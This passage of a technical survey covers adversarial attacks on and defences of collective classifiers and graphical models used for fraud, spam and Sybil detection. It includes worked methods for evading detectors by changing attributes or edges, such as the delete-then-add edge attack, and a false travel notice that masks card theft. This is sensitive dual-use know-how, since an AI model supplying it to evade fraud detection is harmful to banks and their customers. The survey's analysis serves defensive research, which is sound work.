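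Replacing the attacker's maximisation with its dual leaves two minimisations, so a solver can choose the weights and the dual variables together. The weights no longer multiply the attacker's variables, and the constraints they appear in are linear. The result is a convex quadratic program, in which any local minimum is also a global one. The number of constraints grows linearly with the number of nodes and edges. In the experiments, a standard solver solved most of the problems in less than a minute on a single core.

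### Why two labels matter

The linear program allows fractional values, such as an account that is half "fraud" and half "honest". If the worst attack it finds is fractional, the model is trained against an attack that cannot happen.

Torkamani rules this out for two labels by treating each attribute as an extra node. Suppose first that each change incurs a fixed penalty for the attacker instead of counting against a budget. With two labels, each attribute needs to support only one of them, because subtracting the smaller of its two weights from both leaves the best solution unchanged. An attribute that supports "fraud" then behaves like a neighbour labelled "fraud" when the attribute is present and "honest" when it is absent. The enlarged graph is also an AMN, so its linear program has a solution in whole numbers. This is not guaranteed for three or more labels, although every solution in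 the experiments with four labels was whole.

The proof then assumes that raising the price until the attacker makes at most $D$ changes gives the same result as a fixed budget. That step can fail. Suppose two fraudulent accounts share an edge worth 2 if their labels agree, and each has one attribute that adds 3 to "fraud". The attacker may remove only one attribute:

| Attack | Change in score | Wrong labels | Total |
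|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both labels correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one attribute, label both accounts "honest" | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Remove one attribute, label only that account "honest" | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Remove half of each attribute, label each account half "honest" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best real attack has a total of 0, but the linear program finds the impossible one with a total of 1. No penalty per change would make the attacker remove exactly one attribute, because he removes both when the penalty is below 1 and neither when it is above 1.

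Having two labels therefore guarantees an exact solution when the attacker is penalised for each change, but not for every fixed budget, contrary to the published theorem. The method still protects against real attacks, because the linear program includes all of them and $\xi$ accounts for the worst one. However, the weights may be more conservative than necessary.

### Results on synthetic graphs, blogs and news articles

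Torkamani compared four classifiers, three of which are special cases of the full method:

| Classifier | Uses edges | Trained against an attacker | How it follows from the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine (SVM) | No | No | Set the edge weights and $D$ to zero |
| SVMInvar | No | Yes | Set the edge weights to zero |
| Ordinary AMN | Yes | No | Set $D$ to zero |
| Convex adversarial collective classification | Yes | Yes | Full method |

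The comparison therefore separates the effect of using edges from the effect of training against an attacker.

The synthetic data consisted of ten graphs, each with 100 nodes and 30 attributes. Half the nodes had attributes that revealed almost nothing about their labels, so a classifier needed the edges to predict those labels. On average, seven of a node's eight neighbours had the same label as the node.

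The second dataset came from a 2004 collection of 1,490 liberal and conservative blogs. Torkamani collected their words again on four dates in 2012, removed dead blogs and used the 100 most informative words as attributes. The third contained Reuters articles on four topics: crude oil, grain, trade and foreign exchange. Each article had edges to the two articles with the most similar text.

The simulated attacker knew all the weights and attacked each classifier separately by solving the linear program above. The attacker's budget ranged from 0% to 25% of the attributes present in the test data. Because a defender rarely knows that budget in advance, Torkamani also tuned the classifiers against attackers with budgets of 0%, 10% and 20%.

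Under attack, the full method had the lowest error at almost every budget. The paper gives the error rates of all four classifiers only as plotted curves, so readers have to estimate the size of the improvement at a particular budget.

When no attacker altered the test data, training for a 20% attack budget instead of none raised the error rate by less than 1% on the synthetic graphs and Reuters, and slightly lowered it on the blogs. The blogs' vocabulary had changed between training and testing, which may be why training against altered words helped there.

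The ordinary AMN did better than SVMInvar under weak attacks but very badly under strong ones. On the blogs, its error jumped once the budget passed a certain point, because in one or two of the eight test splits so many nodes had wrong labels that the edges became misleading. In those splits it did worse than the plain SVM, which ignores edges. Errors spread the same way in the six-account graph, where lowering F1's score also changed T's label. An independent classifier would have mislabelled only F1.

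Random changes had little effect on any of the classifiers, even at large budgets. This is probably because many of them alter attributes with low weights, and changes that push a node towards the right label partly cancel out those that push it towards the wrong one. An attacker can choose the attributes with the highest weights and make every change push towards the wrong label. Testing a model with random noise is therefore a poor way to predict how well it will withstand an attack.

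The experiments are limited evidence of how a deployed detector would perform. The attacker maximised the same quantity that the full method learns to keep low, because maximising the number of errors directly is typically NP-hard. An attacker with a better search might do more damage. The attacker could also change the attributes of any node, whereas a real spammer usually can't rewrite other people's pages. Torkamani notes that extra linear constraints could restrict the changes to spam pages or give each page its own budget. On Reuters, the simulated attack left the edges fixed, but they were based on the similarity of the articles' words, so changing the words would in practice have changed some edges too.

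### Robustness as a limit on the weights

The ordinary AMN gave a few words very high weights, while the robust model's largest weights were much lower. A single change to a high-weight word does more damage, so training against an attacker discourages such weights. Torkamani (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, says this observation motivated the next step, limiting the weights directly without simulating an attacker.

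Regularisation limits a model's weights by adding a penalty to the training objective. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) showed that a regularised SVM is equivalent to one trained against the worst change within a certain set. *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2014) extended the result to models that predict many connected labels at once.

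To see why the two are equivalent, write the score as $w\cdot\phi(x,y)$. The vector $\phi$ contains totals such as the number of "fraud" accounts with a certain attribute, or the number of edges between two "fraud" accounts. Suppose the attacker can change the difference between the totals for a wrong labelling and those for the correct one by a vector $\delta$. This raises the wrong labelling's relative score by $w\cdot\delta$. If the same set $S$ of changes is available for every labelling, the worst case splits into two parts:

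$$\max_{y}\big[\,w\cdot\phi(\hat x,y)-w\cdot\phi(\hat x,\hat y)+\Delta(y,\hat y)\,\big]+\max_{\delta\in S}\,w\cdot\delta .$$

The first part is what ordinary training already minimises. The second depends only on the weights, so it acts as a regularisation penalty.

For example, suppose the absolute changes in $\delta$ may add up to at most $B$. The attacker gains most by concentrating all the change where the weight is largest, so the penalty is $B$ times that weight. With weights of 3, 1 and 1 and $B = 2$, the attacker gains 6. If the same total weight were spread evenly, the gain would be about 3.3.

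The penalty depends on how the attacker is limited. If a norm (a measure of a vector's size) limits $\delta$, the penalty is the dual norm of the weights $w$. A limit on the Euclidean length of $\delta$ therefore gives a penalty on the Euclidean length of $w$. This is close to the regularisation that many models already use, so those models have some protection even if they weren't designed to resist attacks.

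Lowd points out that this attacker differs slightly from the one in the 2013 method. This attacker changes the totals directly, and some of these changes may not correspond to any possible change in the graph. Torkamani shows how to choose a set $S$ large enough to include the effect of every real attack within a budget. Training against $S$ gives an upper bound on the damage but may limit the weights more than necessary.

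The larger set can also cover edge changes. For the blogs, Torkamani allowed up to $B_w$ changes to words and $B_e$ to edges. The penalty is then the larger of $4B_w$ times the highest word weight and $4B_e$ times the highest edge weight. The experiments used the same value for both budgets, although an edge may be much harder to change than a word.

Torkamani trained a robust model and an ordinary one on the blogs' words from 2004 and tested both on the words from each year from 2003 to 2013. The two had similar error rates in 2004, but the robust model's was often substantially lower in other years. The yearly error rates appear only as a plotted curve. Nobody attacked the models, so the experiment shows that the penalty helped with natural changes in political vocabulary. The robust model has not been tested against an attacker who chooses the most damaging words and edges.

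### A game between a spammer and a search engine

Both methods assume that the attacker's only goal is to make the classifier do badly. Lowd, Lessley and De Raj (2014), in *Towards Adversarial Reasoning in Statistical Relational Domains*, describe a more general game in which each side has its own goals, expressed as weighted formulas in an MLN. The leader acts first, and the follower sees that action and chooses the best response.

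In the web-spam example, the leader is a spammer who chooses which words and links to modify, and the follower is a search engine that labels the modified pages as spam or legitimate. The spammer's utility is the number of spam pages that escape detection, minus a penalty for each modification. The search engine's utility is the score of its MLN, so its best response is the MAP labelling.

Let $a_s$ be the spammer's modifications, $a_o$ the search engine's labels, and $u_s$ and $u_o$ the weights in their utilities. With $\phi$ now counting how often each formula holds, the spammer's problem is

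$$\max_{a_s}\ u_s\cdot\phi(a_o,a_s)\quad\text{where}\quad a_o=\arg\max_{a}\ u_o\cdot\phi(a,a_s).$$

Solving this directly would mean running MAP inference for every possible set of modifications. Lowd and colleagues instead require only that the search engine's labelling score at least as high as a single reference labelling $a'_o$, for which they use the true labels. They then add this requirement to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$:

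$$\max_{a_s,\,a_o}\ u_s\cdot\phi(a_o,a_s)+\lambda\big[\,u_o\cdot\phi(a_o,a_s)-u_o\cdot\phi(a'_o,a_s)\,\big].$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the whole expression is a weighted sum of formula counts. An ordinary MAP solver can therefore choose the modifications and the labels together, and repeating the calculation with other values of $\lambda$ can tighten the approximation. (The paper's final formula for the combined weights has the signs of the two $\lambda$ terms reversed, which matters to anyone implementing it.)

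Using only one reference labelling can make the spammer look too successful. Suppose that after some modifications the true labelling of three spam pages scores 5, a labelling that misses all three scores 5.1, and one that misses a single page scores 7. The search engine would choose the last and miss one page. But the simplified problem also allows the labelling that misses all three, because it scores higher than the true one, and that labelling gives the spammer more utility. A defender would then overestimate the damage and might prepare for the wrong attack.

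Lowd and colleagues consider the approximation reasonable if the search engine's high-scoring labellings are mostly similar. Otherwise, they suggest adding more reference labellings, each with its own multiplier. In the example above, adding the labelling that scores 7 would correct the prediction.

The game also assumes that the spammer knows the search engine's weights and can predict its response exactly. A real spammer would often have to guess the weights from which pages get through, and the search engine might retrain its model afterwards. The simplified version omits random events, such as a user reporting a page, which Lowd and colleagues leave to future work. MAP inference in an MLN is often approximate, so a solver may miss the spammer's best option. Their position paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much these assumptions matter.

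The same calculation could help train a more robust model. A solver would look for the modifications and wrong labels that most violate the required margin, add them to the training constraints, update the weights and repeat. Lowd and colleagues describe the 2013 method as a special case of this approach.

### Why the 2013 method excludes edge changes

Spammers can change links, but the attacker in convex adversarial collective classification can change only attributes. An attribute that supports "fraud" can become an extra node tied to that label, which keeps the enlarged graph associative. An edge supports whichever label its endpoints share, so it can't be tied to one label in this way, and treating edges as variables breaks the associativity the method depends on. Torkamani expected that training against added and deleted edges would almost certainly be non-convex, and Zhou and Vorobeychik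 later had to relax the attacker's problem to make it tractable.

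## Adding and deleting edges in Markov networks and belief propagation

In *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, Zhou and Vorobeychik train an associative Markov network (AMN) against an attacker who changes edges but not attributes. They start from the same margin-based training that Torkamani and Lowd used against altered attributes. Changes to edges are harder to handle, and their method is approximate even with two labels.

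### Training against deleted edges

Consider first an attacker who can only delete edges. Each edge gets a variable $e_{ij}$, which is 1 if the attacker keeps the edge and 0 if the attacker deletes it. The attacker may delete at most $D^-$ edges. Let $s_i^k$ be the score that node $i$'s attributes give to label $k$, and let $r_{ij}(y)=\sum_k w_e^k\,y_i^k\,y_j^k$ be the reward that an edge earns under the labelling $y$. Training then has to cover the worst combination of deleted edges and wrong labels:

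$$\xi\ \ge\ \max_{y,\,e}\Big[\sum_{i,k}s_i^k\,(y_i^k-\hat y_i^k)+\sum_{(i,j)\in E}e_{ij}\,\big(r_{ij}(y)-r_{ij}(\hat y)\big)+\Delta(y,\hat y)\Big].$$

Deleting an edge removes its reward from every labelling in which its endpoints agree, including the correct one. The attacker therefore gains most from deleting edges that support the correct labels but not the wrong ones.

Multiplying $e_{ij}$ by $r_{ij}(y)$ gives terms of the form $y_i^k y_j^k e_{ij}$. Each is a product of three binary variables and equals 1 only if both endpoints have label $k$ and the edge is kept. Zhou and Vorobeychik replace this product with a variable $z_{ij}^k$ that is at most as large as each of the three factors, as Torkamani did for attributes. They then allow fractional values, which gives a linear program.

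Fractional values in the linear program can make the attacker look stronger than any real one. For example, suppose two fraudulent accounts share an edge worth 4 if their labels agree, and each account's attributes add 2 to "fraud". No real attack gains anything. Leaving both labels correct gives a total of 0, deleting the edge and mislabelling one account gives −1, and mislabelling both gives −2. But the linear program can half-delete the edge and label each account half "fraud" and half "honest". This labelling still gets the full 4 from the edge, half through each label, while the correct labelling gets only 2. Subtracting 2 for the attributes from that difference of 2, and adding 1 for the two half-wrong labels, gives a total of 1.

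This happens even with no limit on deletions. Having only two labels therefore does not guarantee an exact solution, although it does when an attacker is penalized for each changed attribute.

Duality again turns training into a single convex quadratic program. Because the attacker's linear program also includes impossible attacks, training minimises an upper bound on the true objective. (The published quadratic program subtracts $D^-$ times the budget's dual variable. This is right only if $D^-$ counts the edges that remain, so anyone implementing the method should use $|E|-D^-$ there instead.)

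### What the rounding guarantees

An attacker cannot carry out a fractional solution, so Zhou and Vorobeychik round it at random. In each iteration, they draw one label, one decision for edges (keep or delete) and one threshold between 0 and 1. They assign the label to every unlabelled node whose fraction for it reaches the threshold, and apply the decision to every undecided edge whose fraction for it reaches the threshold. They repeat this until every node has a label and every edge has a decision.

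A node that is 0.7 "fraud" in the linear program gets that label 70% of the time, so the rounding preserves the node scores on average. Edge rewards are harder to preserve, because both endpoints must get the same label and the edge must survive. With $K$ labels, the probability of this is at least $z_{ij}^k/(K+4)$. If $A_2$ is the total edge reward that the attacker's labelling collects in the linear program and $A_1$ is everything else, then

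$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the rounded attack}]\ \ge\ A_1+\frac{A_2}{K+4}.$$

With two labels, the rounded attack keeps at least a sixth of $A_2$ on average. Because $A_1$ can be negative, this doesn't guarantee a sixth of the best possible damage. In the example with two accounts, $A_2$ is 4 and $A_1$ is −3, so the guaranteed average damage is only about −2.3, which is less than the 0 an attacker gets by doing nothing.

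The rounding also meets the deletion budget only on average, so a single draw may delete too many edges. A second version keeps the rounded labels and deletes the $D^-$ edges that help the attacker most. The proof of the same guarantee for this version assumes that this version always does at least as well as the random draw, but that may be false when the draw exceeds the budget.

The guarantee for the trained model builds on this result. The upper bound that training reaches exceeds the best achievable objective by at most

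$$C\,\frac{K+3}{K+4}\,|E|\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest edge weight in the truly optimal model. For a graph with 1,000 edges, two labels and $\epsilon=0.5$, the gap could be as large as $417\,C$, which is the penalty for a shortfall of 417 when each wrong label adds only 1 to the required margin. The bound is too loose to show that the method works on a graph of that size, so the case for it depends on experiments.

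### Which edges an attacker would add

Most graphs have far more unconnected pairs of nodes than edges, so allowing additions greatly enlarges the problem. Zhou and Vorobeychik let the attacker add edges only between nodes whose true labels differ. They argue that an edge between nodes with the same label gives the classifier useful information, so an attacker would be unlikely to add one.

This is correct when the reward for agreement is the same for every label. A new edge between two fraudulent accounts then adds the full reward to the correct labelling's score and at most the same amount to any other's, so it can't raise a wrong labelling's score relative to the correct one's. But an AMN can have a different reward for each label. If the reward is 2 for agreement on "honest" and 1 for agreement on "fraud", the same edge adds 2 to the score of a labelling that calls both accounts honest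 and only 1 to the score of the correct one. The robust AMN isn't trained against such an attack.

*What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) also supports the restriction. It analyses label propagation on an idealised graph and finds that attackers who follow the gradient of the model's error tend to connect nodes with different labels.

In a graph with two equally common labels, about half of all pairs have different labels, so the restriction reduces the number of choices the attacker must consider by only about half.

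### Results on four text and citation graphs

Zhou and Vorobeychik tested the method on four public datasets, each reduced to two classes of equal or unequal size:

| Dataset | Class to identify | Nodes | Edges | What an edge means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news articles | Trade | 862 | 1,860 | One article is among the three most similar to the other |
| WebKB university web pages | Student pages | 877 | 2,282 | One page is among the three most similar to the other |
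| Cora research papers | Probabilistic methods | 852 | 838 | Citation |
| CiteSeer research papers | Agents | 1,192 | 953 | Citation |

The reported accuracies are averages over 20 even splits of each dataset into training and test data. The defender did not know how many edges the attacker would change, and tuned the robust AMN against a simulated attacker who changed 10% of them.

Changing a small share of the edges made the ordinary AMN less accurate than a linear support vector machine, which ignores edges. The robust AMN lost accuracy much more slowly and remained more accurate than the linear classifier even when the attacker changed a relatively large share. The paper plots both results as curves but gives no exact percentages.

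The attacks did more damage when the classifiers had fewer or less informative words to use, because the AMN then relied more on edges. Similarly, a bank whose account attributes are poor predictors of fraud would benefit most from a relational model, but would also be harmed most by an attack on its edges.

The strongest attacks in these experiments came from the same linear program that the defence uses in training, and a better search might find more damaging changes. On Reuters and WebKB, the attacker could change edges without changing the text that produced them, which would be difficult in practice.

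### The comparison with graph convolutional networks

Zhou and Vorobeychik also claim that the robust AMN is much more robust than a graph convolutional network (GCN). They tested both on graphs altered by a meta-gradient attack, which poisons the training graph. The GCN lost a lot of accuracy, and so did an adversarially trained version. The robust AMN, trained on one altered graph and tested on another, was almost unaffected.

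Zügner and Günnemann designed that attack to damage GCNs, not AMNs. For the robust AMN, the experiment was therefore a transfer test, which measures whether changes chosen to mislead one model also mislead another. The GCN also lost accuracy under the attack that Zhou and Vorobeychik designed for AMNs, though generally less than under the attack designed for GCNs.

The comparison also has no result for an ordinary AMN under the meta-gradient attack, so it doesn't show how much the robust training helped against that attack.

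A fairer test would choose the changes separately for each model and use stronger attacks on the GCN. *EvA* (2025) describes PRBCD (2021) and LRBCD (2024) as the best gradient-based attacks on GNNs. It also avoids training a model on the clean version of the graph that the attacker later alters, because the model can then appear perfectly robust by memorising the clean graph.

On unaltered data, the robust AMN was more accurate than the GCN on Reuters and slightly less accurate on WebKB. About 10% of the Reuters edges connect articles with different labels, which seems to have hurt the GCN more. When Zhou and Vorobeychik removed many such edges, the GCN improved, and on WebKB it became significantly more accurate than the robust AMN. Robust training therefore loses some accuracy when the edges are very reliable.

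### How linearised belief propagation scores a node

Linearised belief propagation gives each node a single score, and the sign of the score decides the label. In the version that Wang and Gong attacked, a node that the defender already knows to be fraudulent starts with a score of $\theta$, a known honest node with $-\theta$ and every other node with 0. The final scores solve

$$p=q+(A\odot W)\,p.$$

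Here $q$ lists the nodes' starting scores and $p$ lists their final scores. The matrix $A$ has a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Every entry of $W$ is the same edge weight $w$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Each node's final score is thus its starting score plus $w$ times the sum of its neighbours' final scores. The detector finds the final scores by applying the formula repeatedly, then labels a node "honest" if its final score is negative.

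In the six-account graph, suppose that $\theta=0.5$, $w=0.1$, and the bank knows the status of every account except T. T's edges to F1, F2 and H1 give it a score of about 0.052, so the detector labels it "fraud". Adding edges from T to H2 and H3 lowers the score to about −0.053, which changes the label to "honest".

Wang and Gong note that companies have used collective classification to detect malware and fraudulent social-media accounts. *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (2025) still lists belief propagation among the main ways to find Sybils, fake accounts that one person controls. *Sybil Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) points out that at least one detection method's guarantees assume that edges between fake and honest accounts form at random. Those guarantees don't apply to a deliberate attack on edges.

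### Choosing the edges to change

In this detector, a target escapes when its score is negative. Finding the cheapest changes that achieve this for every target, with at most $K$ at each node ($K$ no longer counts labels), is too hard to do exactly. Wang and Gong therefore consider only pairs that include a target and let each change $B_{uv}$ take any value between 0 and 1. They also replace the requirement that every target escape with a penalty on the targets' scores:

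$$\min_B\ \sum_{u<v}B_{uv}C_{uv}+\lambda\sum_{u\in\mathcal T}p_u,\qquad p=q+\big(|A-B|\odot W\big)\,p.$$

The set $\mathcal T$ contains the targets, and $C_{uv}$ is again the cost of a change. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much cost the attacker will accept to lower a score. The matrix $|A-B|$ describes the altered graph, since a 1 in $B$ adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one.

Changing one edge can affect every score in the graph, which makes the exact gradient expensive. Wang and Gong avoid this by alternating between two steps. They update all the scores once on the current altered graph, then hold those scores fixed while they choose new edge changes. With the scores fixed, the gradient for a change between a target $u$ and another node $v$ is simple:

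$$\begin{cases}C_{uv}+\lambda w\,p_v & \text{to add an edge,}\\ C_{uv}-\lambda w\,p_v & \text{to delete one.}\end{cases}$$

A negative value means the change is worth its cost. The attack therefore adds edges to nodes with strongly negative scores and deletes edges to nodes with strongly positive ones. In the experiments with equal costs, $\lambda$ was 1,000 and $w$ was 0.01, so a change that cost 1 was worthwhile if the other node's score was below $-0.1$ for an addition or above $0.1$ for a deletion.

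After four gradient steps, the procedure rounds each value above 0.5 to 1 and keeps at most the $K$ largest for each target. It then updates the scores on the new graph. The attack stops when the share of targets missed stabilizes, or after ten rounds.

The penalty keeps falling as a target's score drops, even after the target has escaped detection, which may explain why the attack used almost its full allowance. With equal costs and a connected group of 100 targets, it made at least 1,980 of the 2,000 permitted changes on every graph. Fewer changes might have hidden just as many accounts, so these totals don't show how many an attacker needs.

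### How many targets the detector misses

A connected group of targets was usually easier to hide than randomly chosen targets, because lowering one target's score also lowers its neighbours' scores. Wang and Gong compared their attack on such groups with two simpler attacks. The first changed edges at random. The second deleted a target's edges to other fraudulent accounts, then used any remaining changes to connect the target to random honest accounts.

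| Graph | Random changes | Delete, then add | Optimised, equal costs | Optimised, random costs | Optimised, costs of 1, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2% | 43% | 94% | 94% | 68% |
| Enron email | 3% | 76% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Epinions reviews | 2% | 63% | 99% | 94% | 88% |
| Twitter | 2% | 43% | 88% | 86% | 85% |

The delete-then-add attack needs no optimisation, yet it hid between 43% and 76% of the targets. Defenders should therefore worry even about attackers who know only which accounts are likely to be honest. Random changes to edges had almost no effect, just as random changes to attributes barely affected the AMNs in Torkamani's experiments.

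With costs of 1, 10 and 100, edge changes cost between 9 and 15 on average. An edge to one of the 100 compromised honest accounts cost 10, so the attack probably relied heavily on those accounts. If so, a bank or social network could make the attack more expensive by protecting honest users' accounts from takeover.

The attack also caused false alarms, although Wang and Gong did not design it to do so. On the three smaller graphs, the detector flagged between 3% and 11% of honest nodes, up from 1% or less without the attack.

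The fraudsters in those three graphs are synthetic. Wang and Gong copied each graph of normal nodes, labelled the copy fraudulent and connected the two halves with 10,000 random edges. Real fraudsters are unlikely to have exactly the same pattern of connections as honest users, so the Twitter results, which use accounts that Twitter suspended, are better evidence of what would happen in practice.

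### What the attacker needs to know

The results above assume that the attacker knows the detector's parameters, its training labels and the complete graph. Wang and Gong removed these assumptions one at a time, and the attack remained effective.

The attacker does not need to know $\theta$. Doubling it doubles every score and changes no signs, so the labels stay the same. The edge weight matters a little more. On the Epinions graph, where the true weight was 0.01, an attacker who assumed 0.5 still hid 88% of the targets, compared with 99% for one who knew the true value.

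An attacker without the training labels can make substitute labels using their own accounts and a sample of others presumed to be honest. As this substitute set grew, the share of targets missed rose quickly, then levelled off near the result with full knowledge.

In the partial-graph test, the attacker knew their own accounts and a connected region of honest ones. An attacker who knew 20% of the honest nodes did nearly as well as one who knew the complete graph, even though the detector used the whole graph. Wang and Gong also tested an attacker who lacked all three kinds of information and found similar patterns. Keeping the model and most of the graph secret would therefore offer little protection.

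### Transfer between collective classification and graph neural networks

An attacker may not know which type of model a defender uses. Wang and Gong took the edge changes they had chosen for linearised belief propagation and tested them on other methods. They also ran Nettack, which chooses its changes to mislead a GCN. The table gives the share of a connected group of targets that each method missed on the Facebook graph, with equal costs and at most 20 changes per target:

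| Method | No attack | Attack made for linearised belief propagation | Attack made for GCNs (Nettack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised belief propagation | 0% | 94% | 22% |
| Belief propagation with learned edge weights | 0% | 93% | 13% |
| Loopy belief propagation | 1% | 92% | 28% |
| Random walk | 3% | 92% | 33% |
| LINE | 1% | 85% | 58% |
| GCN | 5% | 54% | 64% |

The random-walk method spreads scores from known nodes along the edges. LINE learns a representation of each node from its connections and then trains an ordinary classifier on these representations.

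Changes made for linearised belief propagation transferred well to the other collective classification methods and did nearly as much damage to the GCN as Nettack. Nettack, which was made for GCNs, transferred poorly to the collective classification methods, even though they had no defence. This weakens the claim that robust training made the robust AMN safer than a GCN, since the robust AMN may have done well partly because the meta-gradient attack also transfers poorly. This explanation is plausible but not established, because Nettack and the meta-gradient attack are different and neither study tested an ordinary AMN.

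The comparison with Nettack covers only one graph because Nettack could not handle the three larger ones. On that graph, Nettack took nine hours and Wang and Gong's attack took ten seconds. Wang and Gong's attack also had more freedom because, unlike Nettack, it did not have to preserve the graph's degree distribution.

The attack remained effective when transferred to the other collective classification methods on the larger graphs. On Twitter, these methods missed 80% to 82% of a connected group of targets. On Enron, the GCN missed 58% after the attack, up from 28% before it.

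### Later work on Markov networks and logic-based models

Few researchers seem to have continued this line of work. *From Bi-Level to One-Level* (2022) develops edge attacks on anomaly detectors such as OddBall. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019) attacks label propagation, a close relative of linearised belief propagation, but changes the training labels or attributes.

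In the closest successor, *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Dou, Ma and colleagues study fake reviews. They treat a review as an edge between an account and a product, and let the spammer add reviews but not delete them. One of their attacks runs linearised belief propagation after each fake review and posts the next one from whichever of the spammer's accounts looks least suspicious. They measure success by the estimated effect on the products' revenue.

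Against GANG, a detector based on linearised belief propagation, this careful choice of account had an effect of 4.89 on Yelp reviews from Chicago, about the same as the 4.90 from choosing at random among accounts with more than ten past reviews. New accounts that posted one review each had an effect of only 0.53, though part of this difference arises because the measure gives extra weight to reviews by established accounts.

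As a defence, Dou and colleagues combined five detectors, including GANG and another based on belief propagation. They set each detector's weight by simulating repeated rounds in which a spammer and a defender both adapt. The combination limited the spammer's average effect better than any single detector on two of three Yelp datasets. On the third, a detector that looks for unusually dense groups of accounts and products did better alone.

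Other recent work uses Markov networks to protect a different model. *Post-Hoc Robustness Enhancement in Graph Neural Networks with Conditional Random Fields* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) builds a Markov network whose nodes are possible inputs to a trained GNN and whose edges connect similar inputs, then uses it to adjust the GNN's predictions so that similar inputs get similar outputs. *CARE* (2022) places a Markov logic network over several classifiers, so that a rule such as "a stop sign is an octagon" can reveal an inconsistent prediction. Neither paper tests whether a Markov network over connected objects withstands changes to the edges between them.

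*Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) considers an attacker who slightly alters the probabilities that other models feed into a Markov logic network. Checking whether this can change the output by more than a set amount is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. The result doesn't cover an attacker who adds or removes relations between objects.

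Probabilistic soft logic also uses weighted logical rules, but lets statements be partly true. *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2015) defines its underlying models, which assign each variable a value between 0 and 1. There appears to be no published edge attack designed for these models, and no defence against one. Anyone who deploys such a model would have to design and run an edge attack to learn how robust it is.

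## Corrupted evidence and training data in Bayesian networks and other graphical models

In the attacks described so far, the graph connected objects such as accounts. A graph can also connect the variables that describe a single situation, where an edge means that one variable directly affects the probability of another. An attacker usually can't change these edges directly, but may be able to falsify what the model's user observes or tamper with the records the model learns from.

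### How one false observation spreads

Suppose a bank uses a Bayesian network to assess card payments. Card theft and travel can each lead to a payment abroad, and theft can also lead to a disputed charge. Thieves have stolen 1% of cards, and 10% of customers are travelling. The probability of a payment abroad is 1% if neither applies, 50% if one does and 75% if both do. Customers dispute a charge 90% of the time after a theft and 2% otherwise.

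A thief uses a stolen card abroad and files a false travel notice in the customer's name:

| What the bank observes | Probability of theft | Probability of a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Travel notice only | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Payment abroad, customer at home | 33.6% | 31.5% |
| Payment abroad, false travel notice | 1.5% | 3.3% |

Without the notice, the weights are 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for theft and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for no theft, so the probability of theft is 0.005/0.0149, or 33.6%. With the notice, the weights are 0.0075 and 0.495, so the probability of theft is 1.5%.

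No edge joins travel to theft, and the two are independent until the bank sees a payment abroad. Either could explain the payment, so evidence of travel then makes theft less likely, an effect called explaining away. The lower probability of theft in turn lowers the probability of a dispute. If the bank had already confirmed the theft, the false notice would leave the probability of a dispute at 90%, because travel affects disputes only through theft.

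A detector that ignored travel would give every payment abroad an 8.2% probability of theft. The thief couldn't lower this with a false notice, but the detector would be much worse at telling thieves from travellers.

### Corrupted leaves in a tree

A single false observation matters less when many others provide evidence about the same variable. In *Adversarially-Robust Inference on Trees via Belief Propagation*, Hopkins and Li (2024) study how many false observations an attacker needs to mislead inference in the broadcasting model. The model is a tree with $t$ levels below the root, in which every node above the bottom level has $d$ children. The root is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each child has its parent's value with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ and the opposite value otherwise. An observer sees only the values of the leaves (the bottom nodes) and tries to infer the root's value.

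Belief propagation solves this exactly when the leaves are genuine. Let $X_i$ be the belief at child $i$, meaning the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1. The parent's belief is then

$$\frac{\prod_i(1+\varepsilon X_i)-\prod_i(1-\varepsilon X_i)}{\prod_i(1+\varepsilon X_i)+\prod_i(1-\varepsilon X_i)}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and three leaves of +1, +1 and −1, the parent's belief is 0.5, which means a 75% probability of +1. Flipping one positive leaf lowers that probability to 25%.

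In very deep trees, the leaves still carry information about the root if $d\varepsilon^2>1$ (the Kesten–Stigum threshold). When the root is +1, the leaves at depth $t$ add up to $(d\varepsilon)^t$ on average. As depth increases, random variation in this sum grows at the same rate as the average above the threshold, but faster below it.

How much corruption the observer can tolerate depends on who chooses the leaves:

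| Which leaves change | Result in deep trees |
|---|---|
| Each leaf flips by chance, with a fixed probability below one half | The observer can still infer the root accurately whenever $d\varepsilon^2>1$ |
| Chance makes each leaf available with probability $\rho$, and the attacker decides which available leaves to flip | Belief propagation stays accurate if $d\varepsilon^2$ exceeds a constant times $\log\frac{d}{1-\varepsilon}$ and $\rho$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon$. Inference is impossible if $\rho$ is far above $\varepsilon$ |
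| The attacker flips any leaves, up to a fixed share of the total | Inference is impossible when $\varepsilon$ is small, however small the share |

An attacker who can choose which leaves to corrupt can make the leaves look as though the root had the opposite value. This requires changing the apparent values of about a share $\varepsilon$ of the root's children, then the same share of those nodes' children, and so on, so in a tree with $t$ levels below the root only a share of about $\varepsilon^t$ of the leaves has to flip. With $d=50$ children per node, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and three levels, that is 1,000 of 125,000 leaves on average, or 0.8%. Each further level divides the share by five.

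These flips are concentrated in a few branches, where the attacker must flip about a share $\varepsilon$ of the leaves in each bottom-level group that has to change. If chance makes only a much smaller share available, the attacker can't complete the disguise in any of these groups. Hopkins and Li's proof holds for $\rho=\varepsilon/4$, or 5% when $\varepsilon=0.2$, in any sufficiently deep tree whose nodes have enough children. It shows that the attack causes only a small average error one level above the leaves, and that this error at least halves at each higher level.

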